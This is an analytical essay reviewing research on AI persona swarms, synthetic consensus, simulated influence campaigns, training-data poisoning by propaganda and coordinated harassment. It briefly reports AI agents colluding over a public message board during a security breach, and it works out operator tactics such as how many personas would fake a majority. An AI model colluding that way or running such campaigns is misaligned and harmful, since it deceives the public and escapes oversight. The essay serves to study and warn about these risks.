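Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026), in *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, tested whether agents could agree when they had different preferences. In most games, 36 agents had 50 rounds to agree on red or blue. Each agent would receive 20 pence if the group chose its favourite colour, 15 pence if the group chose the other, and nothing without unanimity. Six open models, which anyone can download, agreed in 165 of 2,160 games, while OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6-sol agreed in 129 of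 180. The gap was wider in the six set-ups that ChatGPT played, where the open models agreed in only 2 of 1,080 games.

AI models now coordinate much better than the 2023 and 2024 models that Ashery and colleagues tested. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia reported in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024) that more capable models can coordinate in larger groups, some larger than people usually manage. Even ChatGPT 5.6-sol had trouble when Jones and colleagues divided the agents into nine tight cliques with few links between them. It failed in all 30 games without messages and succeeded in 18 of 30 when neighbours could write to one another. A swarm's agents would share a goal, which should make agreement easier, but they would be spread across communities that have little contact.

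Agents have also coordinated outside designed games. During a security breach at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, OpenAI's agents used a public message board to collude. Jones and colleagues chose ChatGPT 5.6-sol partly because of this incident. It involved hacking rather than persuasion, but it shows that agents can find a way to work together when nobody has provided one.

### A hashtag campaign among simulated users

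Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) came closer to a real campaign in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*. They put 50 agents on a simulated social network resembling Twitter. Ten were campaigners, instructed to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter users during the 2020 US election. Half of these users leaned towards the campaign's side and half against it. All the agents could post, comment, re-share and follow over 50 steps.

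The researchers varied how much the campaigners knew about one another. In one version, the campaigners shared a goal but had no list of teammates. In another, they also knew which accounts were on their side. In the most organised version, they held a private meeting every five steps, where each proposed three ideas and a separate agent turned the proposals into a ranked list of five strategies. The researchers ran each version three times.

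| Average result | Common goal only | Known teammates | Regular meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of campaigners' re-shares that went to one another | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Share of campaigners' comments that went to one another | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Re-shares by ordinary users per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Comments by ordinary users per campaign post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Audience diversity (higher means that engagement is spread more evenly across users) | 0.624 | 0.616 | 0.613 |

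The campaigners promoted one another about as much when they simply knew who their teammates were as when they held meetings. One agent explained that it was re-sharing a post because the post supported a teammate's message. An operator might therefore need to supply little more than a goal and a list of accounts. The meetings may have helped the campaign get more re-shares from ordinary users, but they didn't broaden its audience.

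The campaigners directed 82% of their re-shares to one another, even though they had no list of teammates. If all accounts posted equally often, random re-sharing would have produced only about 18%, because nine of the 49 other accounts each campaigner could re-share belonged to the campaign. The campaigners probably recognized one another by the hashtag, which only they knew at the start.

Three small runs per version are not much evidence, and Orlando and colleagues did not test the differences in re-sharing within the group for statistical significance. They also point out that a user can adopt a hashtag without supporting the campaign. But the rise from 0.82 to 0.96 varied little between runs, and the comments changed in the same direction.

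The campaigners were much worse at hiding. Their posts scored between 0.89 and 0.91 on a measure of how similar two posts are in meaning, where 1 is the maximum, compared with about 0.62 for ordinary users. The score rose slightly as the campaigners became better organised. Their posts lacked the variety that Schroeder and colleagues expect of a swarm, and this similarity might have exposed them on a real platform.

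### IO Factory

Olejnik and colleagues simulated a much larger campaign with IO Factory. Each run used Google's open model Gemma 4 31B and had 10,000 simulated "civilians" and 1,000 campaign accounts. The AI manager guided the campaign using summaries of its progress. The campaign moved through ten phases, including reconnaissance, writing, amplification and adaptation.

The researchers set those phases and the chain of command in advance, so IO Factory is a weaker test of self-organisation than the hashtag experiment. It shows that AI agents can do all the jobs in a campaign once someone has designed it.

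Every civilian had a score from 0 to 10 for each belief under study, such as trust in public institutions. When a civilian came across a post, an LLM acting as a judge rated it, and a fixed rule converted the ratings into a change in the score:

Δ = *p* × τ × *u* × *r* × λ × *d* × γ

- Δ is the change in the civilian's score.
- *p* is how persuasive the judge thinks the post is.
- τ is how much the civilian trusts the source.
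- *u* is how readily this civilian changes their mind.
- *r* is a weight for repetition, which shrinks towards a minimum as the civilian sees the same post again.
- λ is how quickly the researchers allow this belief to change.
- *d* is the direction in which the post pushes the belief.
- γ is the judge's confidence in its reading.

Suppose, using invented values, that a post has a persuasiveness of 0.5, the civilian's trust in the source is 0.4, λ is 0.1, the judge's confidence is 0.8, and the other factors equal 1. The change is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.016, so a civilian's score of 5 becomes 5.016. The rule keeps scores between 0 and 10.

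Beliefs can also drift when there is no campaign, because civilians read one another's posts. Olejnik and colleagues therefore paired each campaign run with a baseline run that had the same civilians but no campaign accounts or manager. They called the difference "directional lift":

*L* = *q* × [(campaign end − campaign start) − (baseline end − baseline start)]

The terms in brackets are average scores across all civilians. The value of *q* is 1 if the campaign is meant to raise the score and −1 if it is meant to lower it, so a positive lift means the campaign moved beliefs in the intended direction. For example, suppose average trust falls from 5.0 to 4.5 in a run with a campaign against public institutions, and from 5.0 to 4.8 in the baseline run. The lift is −1 × (−0.5 + 0.2), or 0.3.

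The researchers ran 13 matched pairs for each of two campaigns. One was designed to increase trust in Russia and support for eating insects, which rose by 0.130 and 0.132 respectively. The other was designed to reduce trust in public institutions, which fell by 0.336. These three effects are probably not due to chance, but they are small on a ten-point scale, and each campaign had one account for every ten civilians. At that ratio, the water company's buyer in the earlier example would need 4,000 personas to campaign in a town of 40,000. About half the civilians interacted with a campaign account.

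Olejnik and colleagues also completed a run with 100,000 civilians and 10,000 campaign accounts. They used it to show that the system works at that size. Their evidence about beliefs comes from the smaller matched runs.

### Why simulated persuasion is weak evidence

Olejnik and colleagues acknowledge that these lifts do not show that a swarm could persuade people. The size of the lift depends heavily on choices the researchers made. If they doubled λ, for instance, the same post would move the same civilian twice as far. The rule also leaves out the possibility that a post supporting the campaign's goal will backfire and turn a civilian against it.

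LLMs may also be bad at predicting what people find persuasive. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, asked 391 people in the UK for their opinions on three topics before and after reading Reddit comments. They then had six LLMs simulate each participant, using the participant's real starting opinion and the same comments. The simulated opinions changed more often than people's did, but usually by less. The LLMs' rankings of the most convincing comments had almost no relation to people's rankings, with average correlations between −0.04 and 0.02.

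Pohl and colleagues did not include IO Factory's judge, Gemma 4 31B, in the ranking test, so it might do better. But *p* depends on the same kind of judgement, and the simulation has no human ratings to correct it. A campaign that adapted to such a judge could become very good at producing posts that only an LLM would rate as persuasive.

LLM judges can also disagree with one another. *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (Usman and Williamson, 2026) reports an exploratory study in which two LLMs labeled the positions simulated users reached. The judges gave the same label only 43.6% of the time and disagreed about which way the intervention had moved opinion.

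The IO Factory lifts also do not separate the effect of coordination from the effect of adding 1,000 accounts that all push the same view, because the baseline runs had no campaign at all. Usman and Williamson tried to separate the two in a later experiment with groups of 12 simulated users. In each round after the first, every user saw one campaign post and four ordinary ones. The campaign posts came either from a single account or from four accounts in rotation. On a scale from −3 to 3, the shift in opinion was 0.06 points more favourable to the campaign with four accounts than with one when the experiment used one set of models, and 0.04 points less favourable when it used a set of larger ones. Neither difference was distinguishable from zero.

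That result suggests a swarm's advantage may come from reaching more people rather than from speaking in more voices. However, users never saw several campaign accounts agreeing in the same round, so the experiment did not really test fake consensus. Its audience was also simulated, a weakness it shares with IO Factory.

Simulations can still help researchers compare campaign designs or produce data for training detectors.

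### Experiments with people

Some researchers have put AI agents into groups with real people. For *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), Chen, Liu and colleagues recruited 127 people at Chinese universities to play a game in which random pairs described the same abstract shape. Participants earned more when their descriptions were similar. Each group of 24 played 40 rounds. People knew that some partners might be AI, but not how many.

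With three agents and 21 people, agreement was 8% stronger than in an all-human group, and the agents mostly adapted to the people. Agreement was 23% weaker than in the all-human group when agents made up a third of the group, and 14.5% weaker when they made up half. With 18 agents and six people, agreement was strong again, but the group had adopted the agents' style. It described the shape in terms of triangles and squares, while people in the mostly human group had seen a sitting rabbit. The six people also said they agreed less with the final description than people in the mostly human group did.

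An AI swarm could hardly make up three-quarters of an electorate, but it might make up three-quarters of a small forum or comment thread. A stubborn minority of agents had less success. When Chen and colleagues told eight agents in a group with 16 people to stick to their own wording, the agents gained influence over the ideas in the final descriptions, but the group agreed even less than the one with eight ordinary agents. The letter game, by contrast, produced clear takeovers. However, the head counts imply only one group per condition, so one unusual group could account for any of these differences. The agents also weren't running a campaign, and the groups were describing abstract shapes, which people rarely have strong feelings about.

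In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026) used the more contentious question of whether red meat causes cancer and heart disease. Participants read their neighbours' statements, chose the one the group would be most likely to accept and rewrote it for the next participants. After eight rounds, opinions were less divided in a network that was half AI than in an all-human one (a variance of 0.20 compared with 0.45). This conflicts with the weaker agreement that Chen and colleagues found in their half-AI group. But the tasks were different, and Gaubert and colleagues did only one run of each network that included people, so it is too early to say whether adding agents generally brings people together or divides them.

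The experiment in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026) comes closest to the worry about fake agreement in the *Science* paper. In it, 127 people in the UK and the US discussed factual and value questions with three agents in a group chat. The researchers decided which side each agent would take, so the experiment tested how people respond to coordinated agents, not whether agents can coordinate. On factual questions, people changed their opinions fastest when all three agents disagreed with them. On value questions, which are closer to many election issues, the effects were smaller and less consistent.

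Some participants noticed that the agents sounded repetitive or scripted, concluded that the agents were applying coordinated pressure, and became more attached to their original view. IO Factory's update rule leaves out this kind of reaction. That reaction could be a serious problem for a swarm like the one Orlando and colleagues simulated, whose posts became more alike as its agents became better organised.

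## How would fake agreement change what people think?

In the imagined water referendum, a swarm could mislead residents about how many of their neighbours want the sale. The Max Planck Society's press release presents this kind of synthetic consensus as the central risk of AI swarms. Schroeder and colleagues expect it to do two kinds of damage. Individuals may move towards the view that seems popular, an effect called social proof, and the public as a whole may become worse at working out what is true.

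### How many personas make a majority?

Suppose 1,000 residents have given an opinion online and 300 of them support the sale. The firm would need 401 personas to create an apparent majority, since 701 of the 1,401 apparent residents would then be in favour. In general, if *s* out of *N* real people support a proposal, the firm needs *N* − 2*s* + 1 personas.

| Real people who speak | In favour | Personas needed | Apparent support |
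|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 | 401 | 701 of 1,401 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 901 | 951 of 1,901 |
| 100 | 30 | 41 | 71 of 141 |
| 20 | 6 | 9 | 15 of 29 |

The number of personas needed depends on how many people post, not how many can vote. If only 100 residents post, 41 personas are enough, or about one per thousand people in the town of 40,000. Marcus and colleagues warn that swarms could make fringe views look like majority opinions, but that would take more personas. With 5% support among 1,000 people, the firm would need 901.

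These sums assume that readers count accounts and give each one the same weight. Readers may instead notice the first few comments and the number of likes, and Schroeder and colleagues expect personas to like posts as well as write them. A smaller swarm could dominate what people see if a platform moves popular posts to the top, but 401 personas might not be enough if it ranks posts from new accounts low.

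### Following the crowd

Psychologists say people go along with a majority mainly because they treat its view as evidence about the facts (informational influence) or because they want to fit in (normative influence). In Solomon Asch's experiment, participants did an easy visual task after hearing everyone around them give the same wrong answer. They went along with it in 37% of trials on average, as Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) recount in *More Isn't Always Better*. Since the right answer was obvious, many of them were probably trying to fit in.

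Asch's participants faced other people, but Song, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, tested whether several AI agents have more influence than one. They analysed results from 93 people who discussed self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five agents. Everyone heard the same arguments, so only the number of speakers differed. When the agents disagreed with them, people who faced three agents moved 0.51 points towards the agents' view on a six-point scale, while people who faced one moved 0.16 points away. The gap, about 0.7 standard deviations, is fairly large, but each group had only about 30 people. The number of agents made no detectable difference on self-driving cars.

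These participants knew they were talking to AI. Those who talked to more agents reported more pressure to agree, but they did not report treating the larger group's views as better information. Among those with one agent, 3% said they felt pressure, compared with 12% of those with three and 20% of those with five. One participant compared the agents to a high-school clique. If agents that people know are AI can create this pressure, personas that pass as neighbours might have a stronger effect, though Song and colleagues did not test that.

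Tsuchiya and Baba found signs of informational influence in tasks with a right answer. They asked 348 people to make predictions, such as whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and showed them advice from up to five AI advisers. Each adviser was right 70% of the time. When the advisers agreed, people relied on them too heavily, but a single dissenting adviser reduced the pressure to conform. In the water referendum, one resident who publicly disagreed might therefore weaken a false majority.

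Agreement may also be more convincing when people watch it grow. In one version of Lee and Lee's group chat, two of the three agents started on the participant's side and then switched, one after the other. On factual questions, participants who saw this ended up 0.77 standard deviations more confident than those who faced one steady dissenter. But the unexplained switches made some people suspicious. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people's liking for a topic changed more after they watched a robot persuade another agent than after the robot addressed them directly. A swarm could do the same by having its personas argue with one another and staging a few conversions, without debating any real residents.

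Fake approval can also attract real approval. Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor tested this in *Social Influence Bias* (2013) by giving randomly chosen new comments on a news-discussion website a single fake upvote. The next reader was 32% more likely to upvote such a comment, and its final score was 25% higher on average. A fake downvote had no lasting effect because other users corrected it. This is strong evidence that a small false signal can grow on a real website. But upvoting takes almost no effort, and a reader who does it may not have changed their mind about anything.

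People have also met undisclosed AI personas outside the laboratory. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses 1,532 comments that covert AI agents posted on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The comments came from an experiment that researchers ran without users' consent and later discontinued. The analysis covers the agents' rhetoric, including the identities they claimed, so it does not show whether a group of them could have faked a majority.

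These experiments support the claim that apparent agreement influences people, but not the *Science* paper's stronger claim that citizens follow peer norms "more so than evidence". In Asch's experiment, where the evidence was clear, people stuck with it in most trials. Song and colleagues kept the arguments the same and varied only the number of speakers, so they could not compare the effect of more speakers with the effect of a better argument.

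### When a minority is enough

An operator might not need a false majority. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, random pairs saw a picture of a face, and each person typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on a single name. The researchers then added people who always used a different name.

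In the five groups where this committed minority was below 25%, an average of only 6% of the other participants were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where it was between 25% and 31%, at least 72% of the others, and sometimes all of them, adopted the new name. In one of the five matched pairs of groups, one extra committed person made the difference between failure and success.

If the same threshold applied to the 1,000 residents who had given an opinion, the firm would need 334 personas instead of 401. But the participants had no reason to care which name won. They saw only their current partner's choice, and they switched once the new name was likely to earn them more. They didn't have to believe it was the face's real name. Switching names was more like picking up a slogan, or learning which opinions are polite to express, than deciding who should own a water company.

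Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is not a universal threshold and that emotional commitment to an existing norm can make people less willing to give it up. In their mathematical model, a bias towards the established choice raised the threshold only slightly, but they did not test this on people. They also saw that their work could apply to covert campaigns, and suggested studying the Chinese government's paid commenters, known as the 50 Cent Party.

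### Getting into people's feeds

Personas can't create a false majority or a committed minority if nobody sees them. Lou, Flammini and Menczer modelled this problem in *Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas* (2019), an early version of the work that Truong and colleagues published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2024. The *Science* paper, which Menczer co-wrote, cites the later version as evidence that agents could infiltrate communities and win followers.

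The simulated users in the early version follow one another and see a limited number of recent posts. At each step, a user either writes something new or reshares a post, favoring appealing ones. Bots' posts have no value but can be as appealing as other posts, or more so. Lou and colleagues found that the average quality of information dropped abruptly once users followed about 1% of the bots. If an operator has 1,000 bots, that means a typical user follows ten of them.

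The researchers also aimed the bots at users with many followers. Above the 1% level, this did less damage than spreading the bots' followers at random. The popular users' feeds filled with junk, while many ordinary users followed few bots or none. By this logic, the firm would do better to have its personas join dozens of local groups than to court the town's best-known residents.

The simulated users in Lou and colleagues' model had no opinions to change. The model shows how worthless posts could crowd out better ones, but not whether readers would conclude that most of their neighbours agree. The researchers also chose what share of the bots people followed, whereas a real operator would have to persuade people to follow them.

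### Why a crowd needs independent judgements

At a farmers' fair, the statistician Francis Galton found that the median of 784 guesses at an ox's weight was very accurate, as *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* recounts. This is often called the wisdom of crowds. According to *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity*, errors cancel out in this way only if the guesses are independent and fall evenly on either side of the truth.

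A standard formula shows how much a crowd loses when its members' errors are related. Suppose *n* people make equally reliable judgements, and any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ. A correlation of 0 means that one person's error gives no clue to another's, and a correlation of 1 means that everyone makes the same error. The average judgement is then only as precise as the average of this many independent ones:

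*n*(effective) = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

The formula for effective size comes from comparing two variances, which measure how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value. If a single judgement has a variance of σ², the average of *m* independent judgements has a variance of σ²/*m*, and the average of *n* correlated judgements has a variance of σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*. The effective size is the value of *m* that makes these two variances equal.

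If 1,000 judgements have a correlation of 0.01, they carry only as much information as about 91 independent judgements. With a correlation of 0.1, the number falls to 1,000 / (1 + 99.9), or about 10. Adding more people barely helps, because even a million judgements with that correlation would count as slightly fewer than 10.

A swarm could damage a crowd's judgement directly by adding false voices. Suppose the sale would raise the average water bill by £100 a year, and 1,000 residents' guesses average exactly that. If 401 personas all claim that the rise would be £20, the average across the 1,401 apparent residents falls to about £77. The crowd looks 40% larger, but its answer is £23 too low. The formula does not capture this harm, because it deals with random errors and the personas' error is deliberate.

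The personas could also make real people's errors more alike. If residents read the same personas' posts and the correlation between their errors rose from 0.01 to 0.1, the effective size of the crowd would fall from 91 to 10 without anyone leaving it. *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz et al., 2011) describes an experiment with 144 people in which even mild social influence undermined this effect. Participants' estimates became less diverse, but the group as a whole became no more accurate. Participants also grew more confident as their estimates converged.

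According to the *Science* paper, the wisdom of crowds "depends critically" on independence. This is a little too simple, because people can also learn from one another. *The ambiguous role of social influence on the wisdom of crowds* (Mavrodiev and Schweitzer, 2020) examines when influence might bring a group closer to the truth and when it does harm. Schweitzer also co-wrote the *Science* paper. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalyses data from 2,885 people and finds that the effect depended on both network structure and how people's first estimates were distributed.

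*Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) reports that AI peers can make a network's beliefs more accurate. In its experiment, people rated statements on subjects such as immigration and inflation, saw three other participants' answers, and then rated the statements again. In some networks, a bot that always gave the correct rating replaced one of the three. But a swarm's operator chooses what the personas say and may have no interest in accuracy, so these findings offer little reassurance about swarms.

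A bigger limit is that many political questions have no correct answer to estimate. The formula fits a question such as whether bills will rise, but not whether a town ought to own its water company. On the ownership question, the danger is that residents and councillors will misjudge what people want.

### Reasons to doubt the effect

Most people care more about politics than about what name to give a face. Lee and Lee's weaker results on value questions fit this. Their effects on factual questions were large, at 0.68 to 1.06 standard deviations, but these figures include movement in either direction, so some people may have moved away from the agents. In Pohl and colleagues' experiment, three Reddit comments on each topic hardly changed people's opinions, and the average shift was slightly towards more balanced positions.

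Those comments did not come from a unanimous crowd, though, and people read them only once. The personas imagined in the *Science* paper would stay in a community for months or years. Such long exposure might wear down resistance or give people more chances to notice something odd, and experiments that last an hour or less can't show which. A swarm would probably have the most influence on a new local issue that people had not yet tied to a party or an identity.

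People may also learn to ignore apparent majorities online. In Chen and colleagues' description game, people were less willing to adopt wording from partners they thought were AI, by about half a point on a five-point scale. But this reluctance protects them only when they correctly spot the AI. People were also more willing to adopt wording close to what the rest of the group used. In the group that was three-quarters AI agents, people preferred the wording of partners they thought were AI, though that group included only six people.

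Gaubert and colleagues did not tell participants which statements about red meat came from AI. In the network that was half AI, statements denying that it is linked to disease disappeared. This happened in a single run. Participants were choosing what they thought the group would accept, not what they believed, so an opinion could disappear from the discussion even if some of them still held it.

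A false majority can also push people away from the view it promotes. Song and colleagues found that five agents were no more persuasive than three, and that more people rejected the five agents' arguments and moved further from them. An operator might therefore do better with modest apparent support than with overwhelming support. In theory, a swarm could learn how much agreement to show, but it would need to distinguish people it had persuaded from people who were annoyed but said nothing, and likes and replies are a poor guide to that.

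Some operators might want the backlash. Lee and Lee suggest that a system could strengthen a belief by attacking it with obviously extreme arguments. The firm could use this against its opponents by having a few personas argue so offensively for public ownership that undecided residents moved towards supporting the sale.

A synthetic consensus could also discourage people from speaking up without changing their opinion of the sale. A resident who wrongly thinks most neighbours support it may decide there's no point in objecting. Song and colleagues, like Lee and Lee, measured opinions, not whether people kept speaking up, so this effect is a plausible guess rather than a finding. If, for example, 20 opponents among the 100 residents who were posting fell silent, the firm would need 21 personas for a majority instead of 41.

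## What other harms does the paper foresee?

A swarm could do harm even if nobody believed in its false majority. Schroeder and colleagues expect that swarms could also plant material in AI models, mobilise people for anti-democratic action, drive critics out of public life, make people doubt whatever they read online and undermine trust in elections. Where they describe these harms in the *Science* article, they cite research for only the first two.

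### LLM grooming

LLM grooming means flooding the web with material meant for AI models to absorb. The material can reach a chatbot's answers in two ways. Developers train LLMs on huge collections of web pages, so a model can learn a claim that is repeated on enough pages. Many chatbots also search the web when someone asks a question, and they may then summarise a false page that appeared after their training ended. A developer can block a bad site from a chatbot's searches, but removing something from the model itself requires an expensive retraining, according to *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab.

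The *Science* paper's main example is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites that launched in April 2022. It only republishes material from Russian state media, officials and influencers. By one estimate it publishes 3.6 million articles a year, yet one of its English-language sites averaged only 955 visitors a month, according to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). This design suggests that whoever runs the network probably has some audience other than human readers in mind. The network has no personas who talk to anyone, whereas a swarm would plant its claims in comments and forum threads under many different names.

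NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. Its analysts presented each claim as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone trying to produce misinformation. About a third of the 450 answers repeated the claim, and 56 linked to the network's false stories.

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues found far less. In April 2025 they put 13 prompts to four chatbots, repeating each one from Manchester and Bern. Only 21 of the 416 answers supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers cited Pravda sites, four of them to back up the claim. Nearly all the citations followed prompts about obscure stories, such as allegations about biological laboratories in Armenia. The researchers therefore blame "data voids", topics that reliable sources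 barely cover, so that a search turns up whatever else is there.

Differences in scoring and prompts probably explain part of the gap between these results. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation even if it repeated the claim with a caveat, and a third of its prompts imitated a propagandist. But data voids and grooming are largely compatible explanations, since an operator can fill a void on purpose. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, describes grooming as an attempt to do that. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could work this way, but think the Pravda network copies too indiscriminately to be aiming at gaps. Their citation counts are also better evidence about live search than about training, because a model can repeat a claim it absorbed in training without linking to a source.

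Two tests reported in the summer of 2026 produced results between these extremes. The British think tank Demos ran one, using claims from a fake human rights group founded by the late Russian mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin (Nilsson-Julien, *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, 2026). NPR and NewsGuard ran the other together (NPR, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026). The four tests used different claims and definitions, so the table gives only a rough comparison.

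| Test | What the testers asked about | Answers that repeated or served the falsehood | Answers that rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, published March 2025 | 15 Pravda claims, 10 chatbots | 33.6% | 48.2% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 prompts on Kremlin-linked claims, 4 chatbots | 5% | Not measured separately |
| Demos, published July 2026 | 50 claims from the fake rights group, 5 models | 16.6% | 52% |
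| NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 | 15 Russian, Chinese and Iranian claims, 6 chatbots | About 25%, including muddled answers | About 75% |

NPR also found that the chatbots left false claims unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did, although the AI summaries that search engines now place above those results did worse. Demos tested some models that the public doesn't normally use, including one that OpenAI said it had retired. So live search lets propaganda into answers, but for someone asking in English, a chatbot may still be a safer place to start than a list of links.

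The training route is harder to test. DFRLab examined Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers draw on, and found roughly 40,000 English-language Pravda pages by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. That is a tiny share of the archive, whose monthly releases each contain about two billion items. Models also don't learn everything in the archive. When the researchers gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the opening of an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT, it completed the text almost word for word. But it reproduced nothing from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although the archive held nearly 10,000 pages from that site. DFRLab could not properly test Pravda articles because most of them appeared after the model's training data ended.

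Developers can also remove known propaganda sites from training data, and *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports doing this with the Pravda network. NewsGuard points out that the network keeps adding domains and that its stories remain available from the original sources. A swarm's comments would be even harder to filter by web address because they would appear on other people's websites.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied this kind of planted comment without posting any on real sites. They estimated that about 0.13% of the web pages in a crawl could carry one into a training set. They then trained small models on text that favoured one company over a rival. In the largest model, preference for that company rose by 19 percentage points at the highest dose, but less than three points of that increase remained after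 instruction tuning, the further training that makes a model follow requests. Larger models generally kept less of the effect, which is somewhat reassuring because commercial models are much larger than any in the experiment.

The strongest evidence that web text can change a model's politics comes from ordinary state media. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the Chinese-language part of an open training collection with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with those articles. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most of the text had apparently spread by copying.

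Waight and colleagues then trained an open model, Llama 2 13B, further on the scripted articles. After 6,400 of them, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Training on other Chinese web text had a similar but weaker effect. Commercial models showed a similar pattern. When human judges compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions about China in two languages, they found the Chinese-language answer more favourable in 75.3% of cases, compared with about half for questions about other subjects. Solomon Messing, a co-author, later repeated the main audits on current models and found the same pattern.

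Waight and colleagues believe this influence has so far been unintentional. Producing it also took a national media system, a much larger operation than a few thousand personas leaving comments. LLM grooming might be more likely to succeed in a language with little text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found that state media supplies 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in the training collection it studied.

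Independent publishers may unintentionally help propagandists by blocking the programs that collect pages for AI training. Li and colleagues found that state-owned outlets, from the BBC to RT, made up only 0.19% of English pages in 2025. But among those pages, the share from outlets under government editorial control had risen from 39% in 2013 to 93%. Most of the recent increase came from independent broadcasters blocking the collection programs. Outlets may have good reasons to withhold their work from AI companies, but the propaganda remains available for training.

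### Coordinated harassment

An operator could silence a critic without changing anyone's opinion. Schroeder and colleagues imagine thousands of personas sending tailored abuse to a politician, journalist, academic or whistleblower, and to the people around them. The attackers would seem to act independently and would adjust to the target's replies. The target might leave public life before a monitoring team had distinguished the campaign from real criticism.

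People already do this without AI, as some of Meta's takedowns show, but AI would make the messages more varied. Someone can quickly mute fifty accounts that send the same insult, but fifty apparent neighbours who each raise a different complaint are harder to dismiss. In the imagined water referendum, suppose the firm had 50 personas each send four hostile messages a day to the council official who wrote the report on bills. She would get 200 a day, many of them seemingly from residents she is supposed to serve.

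This would be easier for a swarm than creating a false majority. It would take dozens of personas instead of hundreds, and the firm could easily see whether it was working, because anyone can tell when an official stops posting. The campaign would fail if she stopped reading messages from strangers, though she would then also hear less from real residents.

Targets might also stay in their jobs but avoid certain subjects. In their paper on Africa, Schroeder and colleagues cite research from Ethiopia and Mali in which pressure on fact-checkers and difficulty reaching reliable sources led them away from sensitive political claims. This suggests that counting resignations would miss part of the damage, although the finding isn't about AI-written abuse.

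### Distrust and false accusations

Some operators might be pleased when a platform exposes their fake accounts, because people who learn they have been arguing with software may start to doubt real users too. Schroeder and colleagues call the resulting confusion "epistemic vertigo". Anyone could then easily discredit an opponent by calling them a bot.

Even accusations made in good faith could do a lot of harm. In an online discussion with 1,000 real residents and 50 personas, people who judge accounts correctly nine times out of ten would identify 45 personas and wrongly accuse 100 residents, so more than two-thirds of the accused would be real people. That share would rise if personas were rarer. A wrongly accused resident would also find it hard to prove she is real without giving up her privacy.

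Some evidence suggests that exposing an influence campaign can help the attacker. Alyukov and colleagues cite research suggesting that the people running Kremlin campaigns exaggerate their influence, partly to justify their budgets, and describe an operation that flooded analysts with requests to debunk its material. They also cite studies that link alarm about disinformation with lower trust in the media and more scepticism towards credible content. Warnings about swarms, such as a headline saying AI could "hijack" democracy, might therefore help attackers a little.

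Schroeder and colleagues worry about distrust, but they also see growing scepticism towards unverified material as a protection. These views are consistent if people become more suspicious of anonymous posts but still believe well-sourced reporting. If people come to doubt both equally, the attacker benefits. A test of warnings about AI should therefore measure whether people still believe true stories, as well as whether they reject false ones.

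### Attention moves to the famous

If AI-written posts filled people's feeds, users and ranking algorithms might start to favour accounts with many followers, a verification badge or existing fame. Schroeder and colleagues think ordinary people would then lose much of their audience to celebrities, politicians and large brands, making online debate more like broadcasting. In the water referendum, a resident with a well-informed objection and 30 followers might reach almost no one, even though nobody had censored her.

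This prediction depends on how platforms respond. They could remove fake accounts or, more easily, show fewer posts from unknown people. But popularity is a bad test of whether an account is real, since operators could buy fake followers long before LLMs existed. It also matters who gains the attention that ordinary users lose, because professional journalists would answer for their mistakes, while an influencer with a million followers might not.

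### Divided communities and disputed elections

Swarms could also break up agreement instead of faking it. The *Science* paper predicts that agents could tell each community a different misleading story, using its own language and cultural references, until the groups had too little in common to compromise. An operator would have to choose between dividing people and faking a consensus, at least on a single issue. Personas could hardly convince supporters and opponents of the water sale that they all agreed while also making them despise each other.

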